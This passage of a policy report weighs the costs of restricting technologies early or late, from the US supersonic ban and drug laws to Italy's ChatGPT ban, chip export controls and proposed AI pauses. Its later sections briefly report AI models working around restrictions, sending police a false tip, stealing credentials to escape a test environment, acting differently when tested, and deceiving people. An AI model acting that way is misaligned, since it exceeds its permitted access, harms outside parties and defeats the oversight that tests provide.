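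Laws are hard to undo for political reasons. Dickinson and Frazier point out that firms reorganise around a new statute, and that some people earn their living helping others comply with it, which gives them a reason to defend it. A bad rule can also spread. California's flammability standard for furniture effectively became a national one, and manufacturers put flame retardants that may be toxic in furniture across the country.

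Including such losses in the example can reverse its conclusion. Suppose the one-year pause also drives away an industry, causing a permanent loss of 10. If the danger is not real, the pause now causes a loss of 12 instead of 2, so its expected loss is 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, slightly more than the 10 it would save. Irreversibility therefore favours caution only if the technology's expected lasting harm is larger than the restriction's.

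### How long do the mistakes last?

The main cases differ greatly in how long people had to live with the consequences:

| Case | What people had to undo | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | NIH's strict safety rules | About 4½ years; little was left after 8 |
| Encryption | The 40-bit export limit | Less than 4 years after the National Research Council advised relaxing it; weak modes stayed on web servers for at least 15 more |
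| Saccharin | The US cancer warning | 23 years |
| Genetically modified crops | The EU's strict rules | More than 25 years so far |
| Supersonic flight | The US ban over land | 53 years by August 2026 |
| Leaded petrol | Children's lost IQ | Permanent; lead also stays in soil and bone for decades |
| CFCs | The thinner ozone layer | About 44–70 years after rich countries stopped making CFCs |

Governments could have ended any of these restrictions quickly. They cannot speed up the breakdown of CFCs in the stratosphere or give adults back the IQ points they lost as children. In that sense, a restriction that came too early is easier to undo than the harm from one that came too late. But the option to lift a restriction doesn't help the people who go without the technology unless governments use it.

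Restrictions were repealed fastest when influential people pushed for it. Biologists wanted NIH's rules relaxed, and software companies stood to lose foreign customers. A ban on a product that hardly exists yet creates few such opponents, which helps explain why the supersonic ban lasted so long.

### The ban on supersonic flight

An aircraft flying faster than sound creates shock waves that people on the ground hear as a crack like thunder. They hear it all along the plane's route, in a strip about a mile wide for every 1,000 feet of altitude, so a plane at 50,000 feet can disturb people across about 50 miles.

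The US government knew that the noise was a problem before it imposed a ban. From February to July 1964, aircraft produced 1,253 sonic booms over Oklahoma City, scheduled at eight a day to imitate a supersonic airline service. Researchers interviewed almost 3,000 residents three times, as Borsky reports in *Community Reactions to Sonic Booms in the Oklahoma City Area*. In the first 11 weeks, more than 90% thought they could learn to live with eight booms a day. That share fell to 73% in the last seven weeks, when 56% were seriously annoyed.

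The booms also became stronger during the study. Their average pressure rose from 1.13 to 1.60 pounds per square foot, so the growing annoyance does not prove that people were simply getting tired of them. Residents filed 4,530 damage claims, although engineers found little more than cracked paint in the test houses. The study did not include night booms, which might have bothered people more.

In 1971 Congress stopped funding an American supersonic airliner, the Boeing 2707, which was too heavy, too noisy and over budget. The next year it told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to control sonic booms. Congress did not require a ban, but the FAA imposed one in 1973. Civil aircraft could no longer fly faster than sound over the United States without special permission, which was available mainly for tests.

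The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), which proposes repealing the ban, explains that researchers in 1973 could not identify an acceptable level of sonic boom. The agency stressed that it objected to the noise, not the speed. It expected that aircraft might one day fly faster than sound without a boom reaching the ground, and it let manufacturers apply for permission to demonstrate this, but it set no date for reconsidering the ban.

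Over the next five decades the FAA repeatedly began to revise its noise rules for supersonic aircraft:

- In 1986 it asked for information, and in 1990 it proposed limits on noise at take-off and landing. It withdrew the proposal in 1994 because it wanted more research.
- In 2008 it announced that future supersonic aircraft should be no noisier around airports than ordinary ones.
- In 2011 it told a public meeting that research had progressed far enough to revisit the issue of booms.
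- In 2018 Congress ordered it to take the lead on supersonic policy. It proposed new take-off and landing limits in 2020, then turned to working on an international standard instead.

The US ban on supersonic flight over land was still in force on 25 August 2026, according to DLA Piper (2026). President Trump had ordered the FAA in June 2025 to repeal it by 3 December. The agency published its proposal on 2 July 2026, seven months after that deadline, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*. The House of Representatives passed a bill in March 2026 to make the FAA lift the ban within a year, and a Senate committee approved a similar bill in July.

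The proposal would allow supersonic flight if the boom's pressure at ground level stayed at or below 0.11 pounds per square foot, less than a tenth of the average in Oklahoma City. Pilots could stay within this limit by flying high and only slightly faster than sound. Sound travels faster in the warmer air below, which bends the shock waves upwards before they reach the ground. The company Boom Supersonic demonstrated the technique in February 2025. Airlines would still have to wait for aircraft that meet new limits on take-off and landing noise, and the FAA's deadline for those limits is June 2027.

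Specialists in aircraft noise object that pressure is a poor measure of how annoying a boom is, because it ignores pitch and how suddenly the sound arrives. *The FAA's Supersonic Overland Rule Draws Fire Over Its Sonic-Boom Metric* (de Vries, 2026) reports that experts advising the United Nations' aviation agency compared about 70 possible measures in 2014 and rejected pressure early on. Environmental groups also object to how much fuel supersonic jets burn. The FAA itself writes that the concerns behind the 1973 ban "remain true today". The ban therefore addressed a real noise problem and was not a regulatory false positive, although the FAA could have set a noise limit and left speed unrestricted.

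Dourado and Hammond (2016), in *Make America Boom Again*, blame the ban on supersonic flight over land for preventing a supersonic industry. They think the industry would have started with business jets, whose owners can pay high prices, then moved to cheaper airliners as manufacturers gained experience. Only about a quarter of flights by small civil aircraft are over water, so the ban removed most of this market. In a survey of business jet operators, most put the chance of buying a supersonic jet at zero with the ban and at 50% without it. Market studies predicted sales of 180 to 600 jets over ten to twenty years, but companies hoping to build the jets produced or commissioned most of those studies.

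The ban's effect on airliners is less clear. Airlines had ordered more than 70 Concordes, supersonic airliners built by Britain and France, but cancelled most of the orders after oil prices jumped in 1973. Only 14 entered passenger service. They burned a lot of fuel, and a return ticket across the Atlantic cost over $15,000 in today's money. Dourado and Hammond accept that the ban "merely contributed" to Concorde's commercial failure. In the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Congress should legalize supersonic flight*, Dourado later suggested that airliners might now be much faster if the ban had never existed. Airliners today fly more slowly than the Boeing 707 did in 1958, but fuel costs are probably a major reason.

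The International Council on Clean Transportation, an environmental research group, made a more modest estimate in 2022. According to Scientific American, it estimated that ending overland bans in the United States and other large markets could raise demand from about a dozen supersonic jets to as many as 240. That is a small market for an aircraft manufacturer, and the extra pollution would offset some of the benefit.

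Even a small annual loss adds up over 53 years. If the ban cost $100 million a year, the total would be $5.3 billion before discounting. But the ban may have been needed for some of that time, because nobody could build a quiet supersonic aircraft in 1973. If it became unnecessary only in 2011, when the FAA described the research as promising, the total falls to about $1.5 billion. A noise limit instead of a ban in 1973, though, would have given manufacturers a reason to develop quieter aircraft sooner.

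### Does waiting lead to harsher laws?

Delay can also make later restrictions more severe. If an unregulated technology causes a disaster, frightened legislators may restrict it more than they would have earlier. US drug law is a good test of this idea because Congress tightened it after two disasters.

In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved sulfanilamide, a new drug for infections, in a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. It sold the mixture without testing its safety, which the law allowed. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The FDA could seize the medicine only because the company had labeled it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. A bill to strengthen the drug laws had been before Congress since 1933. After the deaths, Congress added a requirement that companies show a new drug to be safe before selling it, and passed the bill in June 1938.

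The FDA later used that law to keep thalidomide off the market. The American public learned in 1962 how many babies the drug had injured abroad, and in October Congress tightened the law again. Companies now had to prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe. The new requirement would not have stopped thalidomide, which was an effective sedative. Senator Estes Kefauver had been investigating drug companies since 1959, mainly over high prices, and the disaster won support for his struggling bill.

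The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs introduced in the United States had fallen from about 42 a year to 16 after the 1962 law. He argued that patients had lost more from missing good drugs than they had gained from avoiding useless ones. Critics replied that the decline began before 1962 and also happened in other countries, so the law can explain only part of it.

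Both disasters led to stricter laws than Congress had been ready to pass, and their main requirements are still in force. But only the 1962 law looks like a possible overreaction. The 1938 law was also strict, and it spared thousands of American families from thalidomide.

Disasters do not always produce strict laws. The refinery deaths of 1924 led only to the brief pause in sales of leaded petrol. Early rules also do not guarantee a calm response later. The United States already had its 1938 law when Congress reacted to thalidomide, and Germany had regulated its reactors for decades when it closed eight of them after Fukushima. Early rules help mainly by making a disaster less likely. The chance of an overreaction is a reason to set *D* higher than the direct harm, but two drug laws are too little evidence to say how much higher.

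### Can governments make restrictions easier to undo?

Dickinson and Frazier recommend that any law on a fast-moving technology include an expiry date, or sunset clause. The law then ends unless its supporters show that it is worth renewing. They also want laws to state who will review the results, by what measure, and which findings would lead to a change. They doubt that legislators will do this, because voters reward visible action more than careful revision.

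Expiry dates have a mixed record. Thirty-six US states passed laws between 1976 and 1981 that would close certain agencies unless the legislature voted to keep them. By 1990 about a third of those states had repealed or suspended the laws, partly because reviewing the agencies took a lot of work and few important ones were closed.

National laws with expiry dates also tend to be renewed. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 gave investigators 16 surveillance powers that were due to expire at the end of 2005, but in 2006 Congress made 14 of them permanent. By contrast, the 1994 federal ban on some semi-automatic rifles ended after ten years because Congress did not renew it. Supporters and opponents still disagree about whether the ban saved lives, so its end does not show that expiry dates remove only bad laws.

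Legislators also tend to extend expiry dates on decisions *not* to regulate. In 2004 Congress barred the FAA for eight years from making most rules to protect passengers on private spacecraft, so that the industry could gain experience. It has extended the period several times, most recently to 2028. These examples show that a date alone will not make legislators reconsider, but they weren't chosen at random, so they don't show how often expiry dates work.

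An expiry date can also end a restriction that people need, just as the pause on leaded petrol ended too soon. A temporary restriction needs a funded plan to find out whether the danger is real, and enough time to carry it out.

Scheduled reviews worked well under the Montreal Protocol, but a legal duty to review is not always enough. US law requires the EPA to review its limits on common air pollutants every five years. The agency set a limit for lead in 1978 and did not change it until 2008, when it cut the limit by 90% after a court had ordered a review. Regulators are more likely to keep to a schedule if outsiders can sue them for missing it, or if the restriction expires unless they review it on time.

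Another option is a trigger clause, which brings a restriction into force only when a stated sign of danger appears. This avoids restricting a technology that turns out to be harmless, but it works only if the sign is reliable. A 1958 US law, the Delaney Clause, banned any food additive that caused cancer in people or animals. In 1977 the FDA proposed banning saccharin because it caused cancer in rats. Congress thought this went too far, so it suspended the ban for 18 months, required a warning label instead, and then kept extending the suspension. The trigger had worked as written, but cancer in rats was a poor sign of danger to people.

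A vague trigger can instead delay action. In 1975, DuPont promised to give up CFCs if there was enough evidence against them, but it did not specify what evidence would be enough. The company also judged the evidence itself, so it could wait until 1988 to act.

The earlier example gives a rough idea of when a trigger is better than a pause. If the technology has a one-in-ten chance of being dangerous, the one-year pause causes an average loss of 1.8. A trigger causes no loss if the technology is harmless and there are no false alarms. If the technology is dangerous, the loss is whatever harm occurs before the restriction takes effect. Without false alarms, a trigger therefore causes a smaller average loss than the pause if it stops the technology before 18% of the lasting harm has happened, since 0.1 × 18 = 1.8. For leaded petrol, a trigger based on children's IQ would have come decades too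 late, because the first convincing evidence appeared in 1979. A limit on lead in children's blood could have worked much earlier if anyone had been measuring it.

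## What have early and late restrictions on AI cost so far?

Italy abruptly cut people off from ChatGPT in 2023, and the United States did the same with Anthropic's two strongest models in 2026. Both governments let people back within weeks. These episodes provide the best measurements of what a restriction on AI costs, because researchers could compare people who lost access with similar people who kept it. The evidence on other restrictions is mostly estimates and forecasts, many from people with a stake in the answer.

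### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ruled that ChatGPT broke privacy law, mainly because its maker, OpenAI, had no legal basis for collecting personal data to train it. OpenAI blocked Italian users the same day. The company let them back on 28 April, after adding an age check to keep out children under 13 and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training.

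*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) reported that Italian programmers' output fell by about 50% in the first two working days of the ban. The study covered more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, in Italy, Austria and France. It used difference-in-differences, a method that subtracts the change in output in countries without a ban from the change in Italy. If output fell by 10% in Italy and by 4% elsewhere, the estimated effect would be a fall of 6 percentage points.

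The 50% figure covers only releases, the finished versions of a program that others can download. On a typical day, about 2.4% of the programmers who listed an employer or other organisation published a release, and the ban lowered that share by about 1.2 percentage points. Broader measures of the same programmers' work showed no clear change, and releases recovered within days.

Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) replaced that study with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, which covered more than 36,000 users. They compared the first four working days of the ban with the same days a week earlier and found no significant change in overall output. However, the share of Italian users who closed a bug report or other request on a given day fell by about a third. Less experienced programmers were about 10% more likely to be active in the first two days of the ban, perhaps because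 ChatGPT's code at the time contained mistakes they could not spot.

Four days may be too short to see the full effect, since programmers spend weeks designing, writing and testing software. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed 88,022 programmers in Italy, France and Portugal for 16 weeks, including the whole ban. It found that losing ChatGPT cut output by 6.4%, or about 1.3 days of work per programmer in a month of 20 working days, and that novices lost the most. A longer study also gives unrelated events in Italy more time to distort the result, but this is still the best estimate available.

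It measures the loss of one tool, not of AI in general. Programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that also ran on OpenAI's technology. Searches for virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped after the ban began.

The effect on share prices looks much larger. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, estimated how much of each industry's work ChatGPT could do or speed up. They compared Italian companies with similar companies elsewhere in Europe. The shares of the more exposed Italian companies did about 9% worse during the ban, and the effect was largest for small and new companies.

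That 9% is too large to be the value of four weeks without ChatGPT, since a month's profit is only about 0.5% of the value of a company worth 15 to 20 times its annual profit. Investors may have feared that Italy would restrict AI for years, which would also explain why the shares did not recover in the two months after the ban ended. The exposed companies may also have done badly for reasons the comparison did not account for. The Italian stock market as a whole showed no significant change.

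*The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a later, peer-reviewed paper, examined a more direct effect. During the ban, financial analysts in Italy issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts who followed the same companies, and forecasts became less accurate. These costs are modest, and nobody has put a value on the privacy protections Italy gained in return.

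### The suspension of Fable 5

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get licences before providing its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it withdrew both models worldwide. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026, *Sovereign by necessity?*) link the order to concern about hacking, since an earlier Anthropic model had found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. The department lifted the controls on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and users began to regain access the next day.

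*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (2026) compares programmers who lost Fable 5 with others who used an older Anthropic model, Opus 4.8, throughout. It finds no gain from the stronger model, and its estimates are precise enough to rule out a large one. But Anthropic had released Fable 5 only three days before the order, so hardly anyone had learned to use it well, and those who lost it could switch to other good models. The study shows that programmers lost little by going back to slightly older models for less than three weeks.

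Governments and companies in allied countries may have lost more, because they learned that the US government could cut them off without warning or compensation. Woodward and Rogoyski advise them to protect themselves, partly by using open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If many follow that advice, an 18-day suspension could weaken American control over AI for years. Any benefit is just as hard to establish, since nobody has shown that the order prevented an attack.

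### Export controls on AI chips

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Training the strongest models takes enormous numbers of chips, and the controls are meant to widen America's lead in computing power, according to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*. Judging the controls would require knowing how much faster Chinese AI would have advanced without them.

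The cost to American companies is easier to see. In 2025 the government began requiring export licences for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier limits. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a forecast that this would cut Nvidia's sales by $8 billion in one quarter. Elwell's rule of thumb for export controls, that the economy loses 5–35% of the value of lost sales, would put the national loss at $0.4–2.8 billion for that quarter. The true figure may be near the low end, because Nvidia had plenty of other customers for new chips, although it had to write off unsold H20s. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* also cites a study of 30 companies that found no harm to innovation from the controls.

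There is good evidence that the controls have made computing more expensive in China. The Asia Society reports that China's leading chipmaker, SMIC, spends an estimated 40–50% more than its Taiwanese rival TSMC on a comparable manufacturing process, and that a much smaller share of its chips work than TSMC's. The Hudson Institute, which favours the controls, says Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that if China bought three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, it would gain more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028.

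Critics argue that the controls have pushed China to become self-sufficient. Chinese companies supplied 41% of the country's AI chips in 2025, up from less than 10% in 2020, according to *Where Are They Now* in the newsletter eyeonchina. Some of that growth would have happened anyway, because the Chinese government wanted a domestic chip industry long before 2022.

US controls may also have encouraged open and efficient AI development in China. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) counts how often programmers copied open AI projects on GitHub to work on them. Around major US policy announcements, weekly copies per project rose by 0.143 for projects linked to China, compared with 0.012 for American ones. Chinese researchers also shifted towards methods that save computing power. These are correlations, and Chinese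 companies were releasing popular open models in the same years, so the controls may explain only part of the change.

Both sides could be right, because the controls have left Chinese companies with fewer and worse chips, and those companies have become better at using them. In July 2026, British and American government testers tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. On average, it reached step 17, while the leading American models reached step 28.5. Nobody knows how large that gap would have been without the controls. The Internet Governance Project, a critic of the policy, observes that the debate has moved from whether the controls can contain China to how long they can delay it.

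The United States has since found that lifting a restriction does not always undo its effects. In January 2026 it began to consider licence applications for chips of the H200's class case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. By late April Nvidia had not sold a single H200 to China, because Beijing had told Chinese companies not to buy them. Chip controls also share a weakness with the old controls on encryption. As *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes, they cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing a model it has already trained.

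### What have companies lost by holding back?

AI companies have sometimes restrained themselves. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several convincing paragraphs, but withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to produce spam and fake news. It released larger versions in stages and the full one in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students had published their own copy.

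The nine-month delay in releasing the full GPT-2 probably did little harm, because the model had few practical uses and researchers could study the smaller versions in the meantime. The fear that people would use AI to mass-produce spam and propaganda was reasonable. They now do, but with much stronger systems than GPT-2.

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot tried to make its model Kimi K3.1 Pro less dangerous by removing material about cyberattacks from the training data instead of delaying the release. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). The model's predecessor had scored 33%, so Moonshot gave up only about a sixth of the improvement ((90.5 − 81) ÷ (90.5 − 33) = 0.17). The model still led other open-weight models on a broad index of abilities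 in early December, so the removal seems to have done little harm to its general usefulness. The removal also did little to make the model safe, and anyone who downloads it can try to train the missing skills back in.

Anthropic's latest delay is harder to assess. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei announced that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of training, by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment (making models pursue the goals that people intend). In December, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that this would put off dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or 5–7% of the six weeks. Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, and the delay does not bind its competitors.

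If the forecast is right, any benefits from the next models will also arrive only a few days later. Anthropic could lose more if customers move to a competitor during the delay. The main benefit would come from the safety work the company does in those weeks, and nobody can measure that yet.

### Would earlier rules have prevented harm?

The strongest candidate for an AI restriction that came late is limiting children's use of chatbots. In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google that October. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether the chatbot had contributed to his death.

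In February 2023 the Italian authority that later banned ChatGPT had already acted against Replika, another companion chatbot, citing risks to children and emotionally fragile people. A California law now requires companies that run such chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, but it took effect only in January 2026. A similar rule in 2023 would have cost little and might have saved the boy's life. One case is not enough to estimate how many other deaths the rule would have prevented.

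Anthropic reported a different kind of harm in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). Its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. In July, one of them sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, and the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

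A rule against testing models on the live internet would have prevented the incidents that happened during tests. Anthropic later imposed this limit on itself. But tests without the internet are less realistic and may miss problems that then appear in ordinary use. A duty to report incidents would have helped less, because Anthropic could not have reported incidents it had not noticed.

The most serious of these incidents happened at OpenAI, which disclosed in July 2026 that several of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for a test and believed it had isolated them from the outside world. The models obtained login credentials, found a previously unknown software flaw and escaped the test environment. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that rules about releasing models to the public would not have covered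 this incident, because OpenAI was still testing the models. A required outside inspection of the test environment would have had a better chance of preventing it, although an inspector might have overlooked the same flaw.

### Which rules are in force?

As of December 2026, the United States still has no federal law on the safety of frontier models. California has such a law, the European Union has a broader one, and China regulates AI services that companies offer to the public.

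| | In force | Delayed or not yet in force | Repealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | Chip export controls; a California law that makes the largest developers publish safety plans and report critical incidents | A similar New York law, due in January 2027 | A 2023 presidential order that made developers report safety tests, revoked in January 2025; a rule on worldwide exports of chips and model weights, rescinded in May 2025 |
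| **European Union** | AI Act duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026; developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks | AI Act rules for high-risk uses such as hiring, which negotiators agreed in May 2026 to postpone from August 2026 to December 2027 or later | No major rule |
| **China** | Security assessments and algorithm filings for public AI services; labels on AI-generated content | Export controls on 23 AI technologies, proposed in October 2026; exporters must register in advance until the list is final | No major rule |

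None of these rules limits how capable a model a company may build in its own country, or how quickly it may build one. Most require developers to assess, report or label, so complying probably costs far less than a ban or a long pause would.

The newest American commitment is voluntary. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

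1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. It also makes sure that they do not break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the whole arrangement and receives the auditors' reports.

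The second and third layers could catch failures like the one at OpenAI, if the companies carry them out well. But *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) points out that the accord sets no penalties and does not address how fast companies develop AI. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. According to its text, the accord's measures might eventually become law.

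### The largest feared harms

The greatest fears about AI are that people will use it to start a pandemic or that humans will lose control of it. Neither has happened, but that is weak evidence of safety. If the chance of a catastrophe had been the same every year since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, four years without one would rule out only an annual chance above about 53% at the usual 95% confidence level, because 0.47⁴ is about 0.05. Nobody thinks the chance was that high in 2023, but they base that on what the models of the time could do rather than on the lack of a disaster. Those models were much weaker than today's, so their record is even weaker evidence about the safety of the next ones.

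The measured costs of restricting AI are an equally poor guide to the costs of a long pause. Italian programmers lost access to a chatbot that often wrote faulty code, and Fable 5's users lost a model they had been able to use for only three days. By 2026 AI was doing most of the programming at the leading AI companies, and no government has yet blocked such use for a year.

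## How far do these cases carry over to frontier AI?

Governments have little experience restricting AI, so people argue from the history of older technologies. None of these technologies closely resembles frontier AI, but in the four main cases, six features had the most influence on how much was lost by restricting early or late.

| | Recombinant DNA | Encryption | Leaded petrol | CFCs | Frontier AI |
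|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **How fast does harm appear?** | Within weeks, if the feared epidemic had been real | Quickly, in a single attack | Over decades | Over decades | Within hours for a cyberattack, over years for lost jobs |
| **Can people measure it before it is widespread?** | Yes, with laboratory experiments | Hardly, because the evidence was secret | Yes, but almost nobody independent did | Partly, from the chemistry | Partly, by testing models |
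| **Is there a substitute?** | For some work | No | Yes, at a higher price | Yes for sprays, later for most uses | Existing models, for most current tasks |
| **How many must comply?** | Many laboratories, but few funders | Software makers everywhere | A few makers of the additive | A few producers | A few companies for the strongest models, more as costs fall |
| **Can people copy it?** | The method, but not the laboratory | Yes | No | No | Models yes, chips no |
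| **Does restriction stop people learning about the danger?** | Yes, for years | Partly | No | No | Partly |

Whether a late restriction still does any good depends on how fast the harm happens. Lead and CFCs did their damage gradually, so governments that acted decades late still prevented a great deal of harm. A late restriction would have been useless against the epidemic that biologists feared in 1974. AI could do both slow and fast harm. If it puts people out of work, the damage will build up over years and governments will have time to respond. But the OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a test, and a model that helped someone start a pandemic could do most of its damage before any legislature voted.

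Developers and governments can test a model for dangerous skills before the public uses it, whereas nobody tested leaded petrol's effects on children before it went on sale. But these tests can miss dangers. The polyoma experiment worked because scientists knew which infection to look for and because being tested did not change how the mice behaved. Models sometimes behave differently when they detect a test, and good behaviour by a weak model is poor evidence about a stronger one. Companies also do much of the testing of their own models, as Ethyl did through Kehoe, although government testers now check some of them.

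Whether AI has a substitute depends on what a government restricts. If it stops companies building stronger models, people can keep using the ones they have. The programmers who lost Fable 5 managed about as well with an older model. The loss would be whatever only a stronger model could do, such as finding a drug years earlier, and would grow each year the restriction lasted. Withdrawing today's models would be far more disruptive, because companies have reorganised their work around them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues for a long moratorium that would still allow narrow AI systems for biology and medicine, which would preserve part of the benefit.

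A restriction is easier to enforce when few people have to obey it. If each developer independently has a 90% chance of complying, the chance that all of them comply is 59% with five developers and 12% with twenty. Few companies can build the strongest models, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that most frontier development is in the United States, so a short pause could begin there. Many more laboratories had to follow the recombinant DNA rules, but most American ones depended on NIH for money, whereas AI companies don't all depend on a single funder.

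Restricting lead and CFCs did not stop anyone from studying them. The lead phase-down even produced evidence, because children's blood lead fell along with the lead in petrol. AI is closer to recombinant DNA, since researchers can only find out for certain how a stronger model fails by building one. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* replies that existing models deceive people and exploit loopholes in their tasks, and that researchers with full access to them still struggle to prevent this. That is a good answer for a pause of a year or two, when researchers would still have plenty to study, but it gets weaker the longer the pause lasts.

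### Physical and non-physical assets

The question of copying is central to *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND study of nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer chose these four mainly because influential people already propose the rules for them as models for AI. For example, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

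Nuclear weapons spread much more slowly than governments feared. President Kennedy said that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only ten have ever acquired them, and one of those, South Africa, gave them up. Secrets leaked, and a determined country could work out for itself what it couldn't steal. Governments had more success controlling physical things they could monitor, namely uranium, plutonium, test explosions and missiles.

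With encryption, there was nothing similar to monitor. Vermeer concludes that policymakers should be wary of any rule that depends on stopping the spread of software or model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. The attempt to control encryption also damaged trust. In the 1970s the NSA tried to stop another agency from funding cryptography research, and warned that a scientific symposium would break export rules. After 1979 the NSA reached an understanding with academics, which broke down as businesses came to need encryption.

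A thief can copy a frontier AI model's weights, but training a new model takes thousands of specialised chips, which governments can count. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "pause button" that would let authorities trace these chips and block any training run above an agreed size.

Such a control would weaken with time. According to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, training a model as good as GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 in 2022. If costs kept falling about tenfold every two years, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $100 million in two years and $10 million in four. A limit on the largest training runs could still hold back the strongest models, but it could not stop models with today's abilities from becoming common.

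Vermeer therefore thinks the right approach depends on how AI develops. If it is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on hardware that governments can monitor, nuclear-style controls could work. If it poses little risk, private bodies could set the standards, as they do for the internet. If it is dangerous but cheap to build, aggressive controls may fail, as they did with encryption, and governments would have to rely more on shared norms among researchers. The strongest models now fit the first description, but their abilities become cheaper to reproduce each year. This is a reason to restrict early, even if the evidence of danger is weak, because the restrictions that are easiest to enforce may be possible for only a few years.

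Apart from the problem of enforcement, Vermeer expects a moratorium on AI to fail unless people agree on the risks. In 2023 an open letter asked laboratories to pause the training of the strongest models for six months, and even many of its signatories ignored it. Biologists also lost their earlier consensus. In 2018 a scientist in China announced the first babies born from gene-edited embryos, the result of work that broke Chinese rules. Other researchers had known about the work and had not stopped it. When some scientists then called for a worldwide moratorium on such births, many leading colleagues thought it unnecessary.

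### AI has become more like recombinant DNA

In 2015 Grace compared the Asilomar conference with AI safety work on six features that made the AI work look unlikely to succeed. Several of those comparisons would now give different results.

| | Recombinant DNA in 1975 | AI in 2015 | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Is the danger new?** | Partly; mutants and introduced species pose similar risks | More so | AI hacking resembles a known problem, but losing control of AI does not |
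| **Are leading scientists worried?** | Many, though others disagreed | Fewer, and rarely the ones leading the effort | Many more, including heads of AI companies |
| **Is the argument complicated?** | Yes, and speculative | About equally | Still complicated, but researchers have seen some of the feared behaviour |
| **Are the precautions useful if the danger is not real?** | Mostly not, apart from better laboratory safety | Some are | More are, since customers want secure and reliable models |
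| **Can people learn from mistakes?** | Not safely | Not safely | Yes from small failures, but not from a catastrophe |
| **How far away is the danger?** | Immediate | Fifteen years or more | Some harm has already happened |

Frontier AI differs most from the historical cases in its timing and in how worried scientists are. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI researchers, have warned that AI could cause human extinction, but not all AI researchers share their view. The vote at Asilomar was almost unanimous, and AI researchers have never come close to that level of agreement on a restriction.

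In October 2026, as some AI leaders called for a slowdown, American public radio discussed the DNA moratorium as a possible model. Fountain (2026), in *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*, described the obstacle to slowing down as a collective action problem, in which nobody wants to slow down unless everyone does. Here & Now's *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause in scientific research* (2026) covered the same theme the next day.

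Biologists had less of this problem. They competed for discoveries, but there was hardly an industry yet, and they gave up little by observing the moratorium. Grace notes that halting the research completely would have been a vast sacrifice. Grace thinks it is not obvious that a general sense of moderate danger would have been enough, because the scientists also wanted to continue their experiments and avoid regulation. Asilomar is therefore poor evidence that AI companies would accept a long pause, although it is good evidence that competing scientists will accept a short, narrow one.

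### Red flags, steamboats and cigarettes

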